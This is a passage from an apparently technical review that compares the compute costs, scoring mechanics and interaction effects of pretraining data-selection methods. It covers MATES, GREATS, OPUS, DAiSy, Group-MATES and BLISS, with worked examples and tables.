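MATES spends only a small part of its extra computation on keeping its scores up to date. Most of the extra computation goes to running the influence model over a candidate pool five times as large as the text the main model will train on. GREATS and OPUS don't use an influence model and instead score a small batch of candidates at every training step. DAiSy computes each score with a single inner product.

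### Where the computation goes in MATES

Yu and colleagues count the FLOPs for each part of a 50,000-step run.

| Work, in units of $10^{19}$ FLOPs | 410M main model | 1B main model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the main model | 6.35 | 17.67 |
| Probing | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Training the influence model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scoring the pool with BERT | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Selection as a share of the total | 21.7% | 11.5% |

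To break even, MATES must reduce training by these same shares. At 410 million parameters, it has to reach a given accuracy with at least 21.7% less training than a run on random text. Other papers report overhead relative to plain training. By that measure, selection adds 28% at 410 million parameters and 13% at 1 billion.

The share falls as the main model grows because the largest item doesn't depend on the main model. BERT reads the same amount of text either way. Running a network over a token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, and training on a token takes about six, since the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass. With an influence model of $N_s$ parameters, a main model of $N$ parameters and a selection ratio $\rho$, scoring therefore adds about

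$$\frac{2N_s/\rho}{6N} = \frac{N_s}{3\rho N}$$

times the cost of training. About 85 million of BERT-base's parameters do arithmetic on every token (most of the others belong to a lookup table), and $\rho$ is 0.2. MATES selects data for four fifths of the run, so the formula predicts an overhead of 28% for the 410-million-parameter model and 11% for the larger one. The figures in the table work out at 23% and 8%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, scoring would add only about 2%, though nobody has tested whether BERT-base can still predict influence for a model of that size. A lower selection ratio, which Yu and colleagues suggest for larger models, would cancel some of the saving. At 10%, BERT would have to read twice as much text.

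Probing takes about 4% of the total compute at both model sizes. A probe consists of runs of the main model, so the compute it needs grows along with the compute for training.

More frequent refreshes would therefore also add little compute. If MATES refreshed every 5,000 steps instead of every 10,000, each stage would need half as many documents, so BERT would score the same amount of text over the whole run. Each extra refresh would add 20,000 probes, about 0.6% of the pretraining FLOPs for the 1-billion-parameter model. A frozen influence model would avoid the later probes but would still have to score the pool. SemDeDup, a static filter, adds the same $1.46 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

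Three other static methods add more compute than MATES in that comparison: $4.37 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs for DsDm, $20 \times 10^{19}$ for QuRating and $240 \times 10^{19}$ for LESS. But developers can reuse static scores for every model they train on the same corpus, whereas MATES's scores describe one model at one stage, so QuRating would require less total compute than MATES after nine to twelve runs.

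Probing adds proportionally more to training time than to FLOPs, because one-document steps use GPUs inefficiently. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the 160,000 probes take about 14 hours on eight GPUs, which adds about 15% to the training time but only 5% to the FLOPs.

Yu and colleagues point out that more machines could share the selection work, so they also plot accuracy against training steps alone. Sharing the work shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total GPU time. Some wait remains because the probes need the latest version of the main model and the next stage needs their results. A developer could keep training on the old selection in the meantime, but the new scores would then be older by the time they were used.

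### Why a replication found a much higher cost

Fan and Jaggi ran MATES as one of the baselines for DAiSy. Their main model had 124 million parameters and trained on 33.6 billion tokens. Plain training took 28.8 GPU-hours, and MATES took 66.5. Of the MATES total, 37.0 GPU-hours (56%) were spent at stage boundaries, when training stops for probing, fine-tuning BERT and scoring the next pool. Yu and colleagues' own count for a 410-million-parameter model put that share at 21.7%. To use no more GPU-hours than plain training at the 124-million-parameter size, MATES would have to reach a given result in 43% of the usual steps. A version that began selecting at step 2,500, as DAiSy does, took 76.8 GPU-hours.

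The two accounts give different percentages mostly because their main models differ in size. Fan and Jaggi's is small enough that selecting text takes about as much compute as training on it. By their count, training the model on one token takes $8.55 \times 10^8$ FLOPs. Choosing that token means running BERT over five tokens from the pool, which takes about $8.5 \times 10^8$.

The timings agree with this estimate. The first boundary, with 80,000 probes, took 8.67 GPU-hours, and the later ones, with 20,000 each, took about 4.6. The extra 60,000 probes and the longer fine-tuning therefore account for about 4 GPU-hours. That leaves roughly 3.3 GPU-hours at each boundary for scoring the pool, compared with 3.6 for one stage of training.

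The probes also used an unusually large amount of compute. Each one measured the loss on 153,600 tokens of reference text from five benchmarks, using about $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs. Based on Yu and colleagues' figures, each of their probes used about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs on a model more than three times as large. By the same arithmetic as above, probing and fine-tuning took about 13 of the 37 GPU-hours at the boundaries. A shorter reference set would have reduced this time considerably.

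The difference between FLOPs and clock time explains little here. Scoring and probing together should take about 1.2 times the FLOPs of plain training, and the boundaries took about 1.3 times as long. Fan and Jaggi's result is good evidence that MATES takes too much compute for very small models. They didn't run it on their 720-million-parameter model, where scoring would add about 17% by the formula above, so their result doesn't show the same for larger models.

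### GREATS: scoring candidates in the training pass

At each training step, GREATS and OPUS draw more documents than they will use, estimate the first-order utility of each from its gradient, and train on the better ones. They need neither probes nor an influence model.

GREATS builds the batch one document at a time. If $S$ is the set chosen so far, the estimated benefit of adding document $i$ is

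$$U_i \approx \eta\, g_i\cdot g_r \;-\; \eta^2\, g_i\cdot H_r \sum_{j\in S} g_j,$$

with $g_i$ and $g_r$ the gradients of the document and the reference loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H_r$ the Hessian of the reference loss. The first part is the first-order utility. The second lowers the score of a document whose gradient resembles those already in the batch. GREATS picks the document with the highest score, subtracts the matching correction from all the others, and repeats. It never has to update a copy of the model or measure the reference loss again.

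In practice, GREATS replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which turns the correction into a measure of similarity between gradients. Wang and colleagues tested the formula using the Hessian itself on a GPT-2 model after 3,500 steps, and found that the correction made its predictions of one-step changes in loss more accurate. This result supports the formula more than it supports the identity approximation.

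A gradient for every candidate would normally require as many numbers per document as the model has parameters. GREATS avoids storing them with a technique called the ghost inner product. For each token, a linear layer of the network has a list of inputs $a$, and the backward pass supplies a list $b$ with the gradient for each of its outputs. The gradient of the layer's weights is the table of all products of an entry in $b$ and an entry in $a$. The inner product of two such tables has a simple form:

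$$(b\,a^\top)\cdot(b'\,a'^\top) = (a\cdot a')\,(b\cdot b').$$

For example, one token might have $a=(1,2)$ and $b=(3,0)$, and another $a'=(2,1)$ and $b'=(1,1)$. The first token's table has rows $(3,6)$ and $(0,0)$, the second's has rows $(2,1)$ and $(2,1)$, and their inner product is $6+6=12$. The short route multiplies $a\cdot a'=4$ by $b\cdot b'=3$, which also gives 12. For a layer with 768 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the short route needs 2,816 numbers per token instead of a table with 1.6 million entries. For two documents, the calculation adds up the results for every pair of tokens, one from each document.

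If the reference examples go into the same batch as the candidates, one backward pass produces all these lists. According to *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026), which uses GREATS as a baseline, GREATS merges selection with the update this way and needs no extra passes.

The main model still has to process every candidate, including the ones it won't learn from. Wang and colleagues report a runtime comparable to regular training, which is plausible if regular training uses the whole candidate batch. If regular training uses only as many documents as GREATS keeps, and GREATS keeps half, the computation roughly doubles. Fan and Jaggi use the second comparison, which is fairer for pretraining on web text, where there are always more documents to train on and computing power is the limit.

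*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) independently measured GREATS, though only for fine-tuning. Selection added 8.6% to the time per training step, which lowered throughput to 92% of normal. GREATS reached the final accuracy of ordinary training with 88% as many steps but needed 96% as much time, so selection used up about two thirds of the time saved by taking fewer steps.

### OPUS: following the optimiser

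GREATS scores documents as if the optimiser were stochastic gradient descent. Wang and colleagues criticise this mismatch with the actual optimiser in a short summary of OPUS. OPUS corrects for the mismatch and reduces computation by scoring only the beginning of each candidate document.

1. Read a buffer of 32 candidate sequences and 8 reference sequences.
2. Run the main model forwards and backwards on the first 512 tokens of each candidate, together with the reference sequences.
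3. Rescale each candidate's gradient as the optimiser would.
4. Compress the result to 8,192 numbers per layer, and take inner products between these short lists.
5. Draw 16 sequences one at a time, favouring high scores and lowering the score of any candidate that resembles the ones already drawn.
6. Train on the 16 sequences at full length.

The compression is necessary because the ghost inner product doesn't work on rescaled gradients. AdamW multiplies each weight's gradient by its own factor, so the table of products no longer splits into two short lists. OPUS uses CountSketch, a form of random projection that randomly assigns each entry of the gradient to one of a fixed number of bins, flips the sign of about half the entries, and adds up each bin.

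The inner product of two compressed gradients equals, on average, the inner product of the originals. Suppose the gradients are $(3,1,0,2)$ and $(1,0,2,1)$, whose inner product is 5, and one bin holds the first and third entries while another holds the second and fourth. Depending on the signs, the inner product of the compressed gradients is −2, 0, 10 or 12, which averages to 5. Two bins are too few to give an accurate estimate, but the errors shrink as the number of bins grows. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the largest table of weights has 10.24 million entries, so 8,192 bins compress its gradient by a factor of 1,250.

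Wang and colleagues also tried 4,096 and 16,384 bins on the smaller GPT-2 Large. Average accuracy over ten tasks was 39.6% with 4,096 bins, 40.3% with 8,192 and 39.3% with 16,384. These differences are probably noise, since compression is most accurate with 16,384 bins but that setting gave the worst model.

The paper states that with AdamW, the computation needed to compress a layer's gradient grows with the number of the layer's inputs plus the number of its outputs. With Muon, a newer optimiser that transforms a whole table of weights at once, it grows with the product of those two numbers. The claim about AdamW is hard to follow, because AdamW has a separate factor for every weight and it isn't clear how the calculation could avoid using each one.

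### Two very different figures for OPUS

Wang and colleagues report that OPUS adds 4.7% to the computation. Fan and Jaggi found that training steps took 4.35 times as long as in plain training when OPUS chose fixed-length sequences, and 7.27 times as long when it chose whole documents. They stopped these runs early and extrapolated that full runs would take about 125 and 209 GPU-hours respectively, compared with 28.8 for plain training. Choosing whole documents also raised peak memory from 16.2 to 51.6 gibibytes per GPU.

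Sequence length accounts for part of the gap. OPUS keeps half its candidates, so it scores two candidates for each sequence it trains on, using 512 tokens from each. GPT-2 Large trained on sequences of 24,576 tokens, so the scored text was 4.2% of the trained text. The share is 17% for GPT-2 XL, which used sequences of 6,144 tokens, and would be 50% for Fan and Jaggi's sequences of 2,048 tokens. With whole documents it can reach 200%, because OPUS scores every token of a document shorter than 512 tokens. The 4.7% figure is about what one would expect for the longest sequences only.

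But scoring 50% more text can't by itself make a step take four times as long. Fan and Jaggi say that compressing the gradients and taking inner products adds overhead, but they don't give separate figures. If the compression has to process every weight for every candidate, their model would need about 11 billion entries per step (85 million weights times 128 candidates). GPUs are much slower at scattering numbers into bins than at multiplying matrices. A plain step in this model takes only a tenth of a second, so even a modest delay is large by comparison. Compression time depends on the number of sequences and not on their length, which again favours Wang and colleagues' set-up.

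Some of the difference may also come from the code, because Fan and Jaggi implemented OPUS themselves, as a competitor to their own method, and may not have optimised it as thoroughly. The OPUS paper also describes its set-up inconsistently, with random projection disabled in the main runs in one place and enabled during scoring in another. An overhead of around 5% seems achievable with very long sequences, but no published result shows it at the more usual 2,048 tokens.

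### DAiSy: scores from documents already in training

GREATS and OPUS can choose only from the few documents that the main model processes at each step. *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that scoring one example this way takes little compute, but scoring the whole training set at every step takes too much. Its method uses the scores already observed to decide which candidates to draw next. DAiSy applies a similar idea to pretraining, with a simpler predictor.

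1. Before training starts, run a frozen network, XLM-RoBERTa-base, over the corpus and store an embedding of 768 numbers for each document.
2. Train the main model on random text for the first 2,500 steps.
3. Every 200 steps from then on, compute the gradient of the reference loss and rescale it with AdamW's current factors.
4. At each step, read a window of candidates with $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a batch. Score each candidate by the inner product of its embedding and a list of weights $w$, and fill the batch with the highest scorers.
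5. Train on the batch as usual. On every fourth step, also read off each document's first-order utility during the backward pass.
6. Convert these utilities to ranks, and then to values from a normal distribution.
7. Every ten steps, refit $w$ to the accumulated values.

The utilities in step 5 come from the same lists of inputs and output gradients that GREATS uses. If $V$ is the rescaled reference gradient for one layer, that layer contributes

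$$y(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{\text{tokens}} b^\top V a$$

to the utility of document $x$, where $|x|$ is its number of tokens. AdamW's factors appear only in $V$. Multiplying each entry of the document's gradient by a factor gives the same inner product as multiplying the matching entry of the reference gradient, so one rescaled reference gradient can serve every document. DAiSy therefore takes the optimiser into account without the compression that OPUS needs. Fan and Jaggi call these utilities exact, which is slightly generous, since the reference gradient can be almost 200 steps old.

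Step 6 protects the fit from extreme values. In the raw utilities, the most extreme document accounts for about 15% of the variance in a step. DAiSy replaces each utility with

$$r(x) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}(x) - \tfrac12}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of documents in the batch and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. Suppose five documents have utilities of −2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 40. Their Gaussianised ranks are −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28, and the outlier no longer dominates. The ranks also discard the zero point, as MATES's normalisation does.

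The predictor is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It keeps two running totals,

$$A = \sum \gamma^{\text{age}}\,\phi\,\phi^\top, \qquad b_r = \sum \gamma^{\text{age}}\, r\,\phi, \qquad w = (A + pI)^{-1} b_r,$$

where $\phi$ is a document's embedding with a constant 1 added at the end, the age is the number of labelled steps since the document's label, and $p$ sets the strength of the penalty. Refitting means solving 769 equations and doesn't require any old documents. With the default $\gamma$ of 0.999, a label loses half its weight after about 2,800 training steps, so DAiSy follows the main model more closely than MATES does with its refreshes every 10,000 steps. It also has far more examples to learn from. One run produced labels for 13.1 million documents, compared with MATES's 160,000 probes. Each label is a cruder measurement than a probe, but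 there are about 80 times as many.

### What DAiSy saves

Collecting utilities adds 19.9% to the FLOPs of a labelled step. Only one step in four is labelled, so the average overhead across all steps is 5.0%. Refreshing the reference gradient adds another 0.6%, for a total of about 5.6%. The inner products and the regression add almost no compute.

The added time is longer. The table shows how much DAiSy and a static baseline each increase step time over plain training. The baseline ranks candidates by how closely their embeddings match the reference data.

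| Window factor $\lambda$ | Static, 124M | DAiSy, 124M | Static, 720M | DAiSy, 720M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 17% | 3% | 6% |
| 16 | 23% | 19% | 5% | 11% |
| 64 | 51% | 51% | 9% | 12% |

At 124 million parameters, DAiSy added 13% to 51% to training time across the window sizes Fan and Jaggi tried. With the widest window, the static baseline took just as long even though it learns nothing, so most of the delay there must come from reading embeddings and assembling batches. This work doesn't grow with the main model, which is why the percentages are much smaller at 720 million parameters. For the smaller model with a window factor of 4, the added time was 17%. Fan and Jaggi attribute about 3 percentage points of that to reading embeddings, and about half of the 17% is still unexplained. Plain training uses 16.2 gibibytes of memory per GPU, and DAiSy uses about 5 to 6 gibibytes more.

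The 5.6% figure leaves out the embeddings. XLM-RoBERTa-base has the same basic layout as BERT-base, so embedding a token takes about as much computation as scoring one in MATES. With a window factor of 4, a run goes through 134 billion candidate tokens. If they were all new, embedding them would take about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or 80% of the compute used to train the 124-million-parameter model. The true figure is probably lower, because XLM-RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens at a time and truncating long documents would reduce the computation.

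Still, the embeddings don't depend on the main model, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them in every later run. MATES can't reuse embeddings this way because each refresh changes BERT itself, which then has to process the text again. DAiSy's advantage over MATES is therefore greatest for developers who train many models on one corpus, and may be modest for a single run on a new corpus.

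### Learning only from its own choices

MATES probes random documents, so its influence model is trained on every kind of text in the corpus. DAiSy needs no extra computation for its labels because it takes them only from documents it has already chosen to train on. If it underestimates the value of a kind of text early in the run, it stops choosing that text, gets no more labels for it, and has no direct way to detect the mistake.

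The early scores are based on very little evidence. In the published algorithm, DAiSy starts selecting documents as soon as it has fitted its first weights, within ten steps of the first labels. It estimates these 769 weights from at most three batches of random documents, or about 600 documents at the average length in these runs. All its later labels come from documents that scored well.

Ranking within a batch makes the problem harder to detect, because the Gaussianised ranks always average zero, however good or bad the batch is. If DAiSy chose only science pages, the average science page would get a label of 0, and the labels couldn't show whether cookery pages would have been better. This may also have a useful side effect. As old labels fade, a favoured kind of text loses its lead over the kinds DAiSy hasn't been choosing, and DAiSy may choose some of them again.

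Fan and Jaggi saw a related problem when they limited the corpus to 10 billion tokens, so that a run of 33.6 billion had to repeat documents. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, DAiSy repeatedly selected a small set of documents for about the first 20 billion tokens before selecting new ones. They attribute this to its long memory, which reinforced its early preferences. DAiSy used 42.6% of the documents at least once with $\gamma$ at 0.9, and 83.7% with $\gamma$ at 0.1. A shorter memory weakens old preferences sooner, but it also leaves fewer labels for each fit.

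A more direct remedy would be to choose a small part of each batch at random. If 5% of the labelled documents were random, a run would produce about 650,000 unbiased labels, four times as many as MATES gets from its probes. This would need no extra passes through the main model. Fan and Jaggi seem to have tried something like this, because their run with 13.1 million labels had "25% exploration", but their published algorithm has no such step.

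## What is missed by scoring documents one at a time and one step ahead?

MATES scores each document separately, by its effect over a single training step. These scores miss how documents duplicate or support one another, and how a document's effect can fade or grow as training continues. Group-MATES probes documents in pairs to learn how they interact, while BLISS follows a small proxy for the main model over more than one step. DAiSy's experiments on a limited corpus show that selection can go badly wrong when the same documents keep getting high scores.

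### Why a second step gains less than the first

In the one-parameter model used earlier, the influences of separate steps don't add up to their combined effect. From $w=0$, with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on document P moved $w$ to 0.4 and had an influence of 1.12. The gradient of P is now −3.6 instead of −4, so a second step on P moves $w$ only to 0.76, where the reference loss is 2.51. Together, the two steps lower the loss by 1.99, less than the $2 \times 1.12 = 2.24$ obtained by adding separate influences.

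The shortfall of 0.25 has two causes. If the model used the starting gradient for both steps, it would reach $w=0.8$ and lower the loss by 2.08, so 0.16 of the shortfall arises because the reference loss flattens as $w$ approaches 3. The other 0.09 arises because the first step reduces P's gradient, which makes the second step smaller.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* corrects for the first cause. It expands the target loss to second order, which adds a term for each pair of examples that distinguishes redundant pairs from complementary ones. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, the corrected estimate tracked the effect of removing a whole group and retraining much better than summed influences did.

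Documents can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 0, and the reference loss is $(1-ab)^2/2$. One document moves $a$ to 0.5 and another moves $b$ to 0.5. Training on either one alone leaves $ab$ at 0 and the loss at 0.5, so each has an influence of 0. Training on both lowers the loss to about 0.28. A method that ranks documents by their separate influence would not favor either one over a document that changes nothing.

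### How later steps change an earlier document's effect

In the preprint that introduced Group-MATES, Yu and colleagues use a formula from earlier work on data attribution to describe such interactions over a whole run. Suppose that document $i$ gets a little extra weight at step $k$. This shifts the parameters slightly, and every later step then changes the shift. If $H_j$ is the Hessian of the training loss on the batch at step $j$, that step multiplies the shift by $\mathrm{Id} - \eta_j H_j$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. With positive meaning helpful, the effect on the final reference loss is

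$$\eta_k\; g_r^* \cdot \Big[\prod_{j=k+1}^{T-1} (\mathrm{Id} - \eta_j H_j)\Big]\, g_i,$$

with $g_r^*$ the reference gradient at the end of the run and $g_i$ the document's gradient at step $k$. Writing the product as $\mathrm{Id} + R$ splits this into two terms:

$$\eta_k\, g_r^*\cdot g_i \;+\; \eta_k\, g_r^*\cdot R\, g_i.$$

The first is a first-order utility. The second is the interaction term, which contains the effect of all the documents that come later.

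In the example with two steps on P, the final reference gradient is −2.24. For the first of the two steps, the first term is $0.1 \times 2.24 \times 4 = 0.896$. The second step has a Hessian of 1, so it multiplies the shift by 0.9, and the interaction term is about −0.09. (These figures are rates per unit of extra weight, which is why they don't add up to 1.99.)

When the steps are small, $R$ is approximately $-\sum_j \eta_j H_j$. The Hessian of a batch is a sum over its documents, so each later document contributes its own term, and the interaction is roughly a sum over pairs of documents. Products of several Hessians add interactions among larger groups, but these terms shrink quickly as the learning rate decreases. This partly justifies learning interactions from pairs.

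Even without the interaction term, a document's influence in this formula depends on the other training data, because $g_r^*$ depends on where the whole run ends and $g_i$ depends on everything the model learned before step $k$. Yu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate when they describe the first term as a document's influence regardless of the other training data.

### Probing and scoring documents in pairs

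Computing the formula would require the Hessian of every later batch, so Group-MATES measures interactions directly and trains a network to predict them. The preprint's procedure has five steps.

1. Train a copy of the main model on one document and then on another, and measure the total fall in reference loss. Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Fine-tune an embedding network, bge-base-en-v1.5, to predict the result for a pair from the two texts. This is the relational data influence model.
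3. Use it to find more informative pairs, probe 80,000 of those, and train a new relational model on the results.
4. Sort the corpus into 10,000 clusters according to the embeddings from this model.
5. Within each cluster, choose documents one at a time, taking account of those already chosen.

The network gives each document $x$ an embedding $h_x$ and a separate influence score $s_x = w\cdot h_x$, much as MATES does. For a pair it predicts

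$$\Theta(x_1, x_2) = s_1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{sim}(h_1,h_2)}{\beta}\right) s_2,$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Training adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a starting value of 1, at which the formula becomes

$$\Theta(x_1,x_2) = s_1 + (1-\mathrm{sim})\, s_2.$$

For example, two documents with separate influences of 2 and 1.5 have a summed influence of 3.5. If their similarity is 0.8, the pair scores $2 + 0.2\times 1.5 = 2.3$, well below the sum, which Yu and colleagues call cancellation. If they are unrelated, with a similarity of 0, the pair scores exactly 3.5. If their similarity is −0.5, the pair scores $2 + 1.5\times 1.5 = 4.25$, more than the sum, which Yu and colleagues call amplification.

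An exact copy adds nothing under the formula's starting values, but the second step on P still gained 78% as much as the first. The formula can match that result with $\beta$ at about 4.5, so the starting values matter less than what the network learns from the probes.

The formula has other limits for any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It only rescales a document's separate influence, so it would give the two documents that moved $a$ and $b$ a joint score of 0. The score also depends on the order of the documents. The pair at similarity 0.8 scores 1.9 instead of 2.3 if the document with an influence of 1.5 comes first. The same embedding supplies both the separate score and the similarity, so two documents with very high scores will tend to have similar embeddings, which makes it hard for the network to represent them as complementary.

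Random pairs of web documents reveal little about interactions because most are barely related, so step 3 looks for more informative pairs. From a pool of 800,000 documents, the first version of the relational model picks 1,000 with high predicted influence and 1,000 with low. For each, it picks 20 similar documents and 20 dissimilar ones, which gives the 80,000 pairs. One round of this raised the highest Spearman correlation on validation pairs by 0.2, and a second round added little. If the validation set also changed, part of that rise could come from the new pairs being easier to rank, since their influences are more extreme.

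Group-MATES extends pair scores to larger sets by giving each remaining candidate the sum of its pair scores with every document chosen so far. Suppose it has chosen one document, with an influence of 2, and two candidates remain. One has an influence of 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 to the chosen document, and the other has an influence of 1.2 and a similarity of 0. If the candidate is placed first in each pair, the totals are $1.5 + 0.2\times 2 = 1.9$ and $1.2 + 2 = 3.2$, so Group-MATES chooses the second candidate even though it has less influence on its own. The preprint gives the rule as choosing the lowest total, but this must be a slip, since the same paper uses positive influence to mean that a document is helpful.

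Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so documents are compared only within clusters. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, but splitting them into 10,000 clusters of 100 leaves about 50 million pairs to compare. This divides the number of comparisons by roughly the number of clusters, and separate machines can process the clusters in parallel. Yu and colleagues found that similarities between documents in different clusters were spread around 0, while those within a cluster were mostly positive. Ignoring pairs between clusters therefore loses little information about redundancy.

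Clustering loses more information about amplification. Clusters group documents with similar embeddings, so pairs with strongly negative similarity nearly always fall in different clusters, and the selection never compares them. As run in the preprint, Group-MATES mainly avoids redundant documents, and it measures redundancy by influence on the main model instead of by wording or meaning.

### How much the interactions matter

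To test whether the early difference between separate and joint selection affects the trained model, Yu and colleagues ran a 100-step decay stage with a selection ratio of 20% on each of five splits of the data. They compared text chosen at random, by separate influence, by the relational model, and by a greedy search for the highest group influence.

The greedy selection nearly doubled the gain that separate influence achieved. The relational model achieved part of this extra gain. Its reference loss was lower than that of separate selection after the first few steps, and its accuracy was about 6% higher in relative terms. Yu and colleagues call the greedy result an upper bound, but greedy search isn't guaranteed to find the best set, so the real limit could be higher.

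They also removed parts of Group-MATES one at a time in full pretraining runs of a 412-million-parameter model. Scores are accuracies rescaled so that guessing gives 0.

| Version | All 22 tasks | Symbolic problem solving (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Group-MATES | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| No interaction term | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| No second round of probes | 23.2 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary clustering by meaning | 23.3 | 18.8 |
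| Random selection | 21.4 | 15.6 |

Removing the interaction term hurts performance more than either of the other changes, eliminating 36% of the gain over random selection. But nearly nine tenths of that drop comes from the five symbolic tasks, and the same tasks more than account for the drop in the other two cases. Either the interactions matter mostly for this sort of problem, or scores on these tasks vary a lot between runs. Each version was run only once, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

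The relational model reproduced cancellation well, and its similarities for positively related pairs largely matched those implied by the probes. It did poorly on amplification, especially for similarities between −1 and −0.5, a problem Yu and colleagues leave to future work. This may be partly because the pair score can strengthen only an influence that is already there.

One of the amplifying pairs that both the probes and the model identified makes intuitive sense, because the first text uses the greatest common divisor to solve an equation in whole numbers and the second defines it. The paper's example of cancellation is two texts about education, one of which gives parents a large role while the other stresses teachers. The paper attributes the cancellation to their conflicting views, but it could also come from overlap, since both texts are on the same subject.

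*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, the version published at NeurIPS 2025, changes the method in two ways. It measures influences along sampled training trajectories of the main model, so a document's label can reflect several earlier documents instead of just one. It also forms clusters from the learned relationship weights. The experiments extend to a 3-billion-parameter model, and the relative gains over random selection range from 3.5% to 9.4% across the three model sizes.

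### Groups that look equal but are not

*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026), a study of text written or rewritten by language models, gives more direct evidence of interactions. Jiao and Xiong built groups of documents whose separate influences had almost the same average but whose contents differed, drawing some groups from a single cluster of subjects and others from as many as 20. When they measured the influence of whole groups of 5,120 documents on a 400-million-parameter model, the group influences covered a far wider range than the averages. Xiong also worked on MATES and Group-MATES, so this isn't an independent check.

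They then trained models on groups chosen at random, by average separate influence, or by measured group influence. Average accuracies over eight tasks were 30.9%, 31.2% and 32.0%, respectively. The gain from using group influence instead of separate influence comes almost entirely from SQuAD, where the scores were 16.2% and 10.3%. Both methods averaged 34.2% on the other seven tasks. With groups of 10,240 documents, selection by group influence was only 0.2 points ahead of random selection and had no advantage on SQuAD. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, selection by group influence beat selection by separate influence more clearly, by 1.0 and 1.7 points.

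The design also favours group influence, because every group had nearly the same average separate influence, so a method based on that average could hardly distinguish them. The experiment shows that group influence contains information that separate scores lack, but not how much separate scoring loses on an ordinary corpus, where both kinds of influence vary widely.

A second experiment varied the amount of redundancy. Jiao and Xiong made pools of 716,800 sequences by rewriting web pages once, 10 times or 50 times each. They compared three methods that score documents separately (gradient similarity, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and word matching) with two that allow for interactions (GREATS and the relational model from Group-MATES). Only GREATS and the relational model improved on the baseline as the pools became more synthetic. In the pool with 50 rewrites per page, giving more weight to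 the relationships raised the relational model's results further. This fits the view that redundancy is the main interaction to worry about. A deduplicated web corpus has much less redundancy than a pool with 50 rewrites per page.

Probing whole groups takes a lot of compute, so Jiao and Xiong also suggest measuring how varied the gradients are within each group, using this to find the groups where separate scores are likely to be misleading, and probing only those. This recovered much of the benefit of probing every group.

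### BLISS: learning weights instead of measuring influence

Joint probes account for interactions between documents, but they cover only a step or two of training. Hao and colleagues designed BLISS to look further ahead without repeatedly training copies of the main model. Its score model scores each document, and its proxy model trains on the documents weighted by these scores. If the proxy model then has a high reference loss, BLISS adjusts the score model.

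The proxy and the score model each have 31 million parameters when the main model has 410 million, and 160 million when it has 1 billion. They have the same architecture except at the end, where the proxy predicts the next token and the score model averages its hidden states and outputs one number between 0 and 1.

The objective has two levels, one inside the other. In the notation used so far, it is

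$$\min_{\theta_s}\ L_r\big(\theta_p^*(\theta_s)\big),$$

$$\theta_p^*(\theta_s) = \arg\min_{\theta_p}\ \sum_i \Big[P_i\,\ell_i(\theta_p) + \gamma\, D_i(\theta_p)\Big] + \lambda\,\|\theta_p\|^2.$$

The second line, the lower level, finds the proxy parameters $\theta_p^*$ that best fit the weighted documents. Here $\ell_i$ is the proxy's loss on document $i$, $P_i$ is the document's weight, and $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the main model's token predictions on the document and the proxy's. The last term penalizes large parameters. The first line, the upper level, searches for the score model parameters $\theta_s$ whose document weights produce the proxy with the lowest reference loss.

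The weights come from the scores $q_i$ by the same exponential rule as MATES's sampling probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

This rule evens out the weights, although Hao and colleagues say that it amplifies the important documents. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no document can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 9, but the resulting weights differ only by a factor of 2.2. The rule may still help because it makes the weights add up to 1 and keeps the score model from changing the proxy's training just by raising or lowering all its scores together.

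In each iteration, BLISS trains the proxy for one step (five in the 1-billion-parameter experiments) and then the score model for one step. Solving the lower level exactly for each setting of the score model would mean training the proxy to completion thousands of times. Each round has 3,000 iterations on a random 0.1% of that round's documents, while the main model stays fixed.

To update the score model, BLISS has to work out how changing a weight would change the reference loss of the trained proxy. The formula in the paper simplifies to a rule that moves the score of document $i$ in proportion to

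$$P_i\,(a_i - \bar a), \qquad a_i = g_i\cdot z, \qquad z \approx H^{-1} g_r,$$

where $\bar a$ is the weighted average of the $a_i$ in the batch, and $H$, $g_i$ and $g_r$ are the Hessian and gradients for the proxy. Apart from the sign, $a_i$ is the classical influence function of Koh and Liang. BLISS therefore raises the scores of documents whose influence on the proxy is above average and lowers the others. If three documents with equal weight have $a$ values of 3, 1 and −1, the first score goes up, the third goes down by as much, and the second doesn't move, although training on that document would help.

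### Does BLISS really look further than one step?

The inverse Hessian accounts for more than one step of training because it represents training the proxy until it converges. BLISS approximates $z$ with three steps of gradient descent, each with a step size of 0.01, but the published algorithm doesn't specify the starting point. If $z$ starts from zero each time, it ends up at roughly 0.03 times the reference gradient wherever the curvature is well below 30, and $a_i$ is then little more than a first-order utility on the proxy. If BLISS instead carries $z$ over from one iteration to the next, the correction for curvature has thousands of steps to build up.

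The proxy's own training also captures a longer-term effect that a one-step probe of a fixed checkpoint can't detect. The proxy learns from the weighted documents throughout a round, so once it has learned most of what it can from a favoured kind of text, more of that text has less influence and its score should fall.
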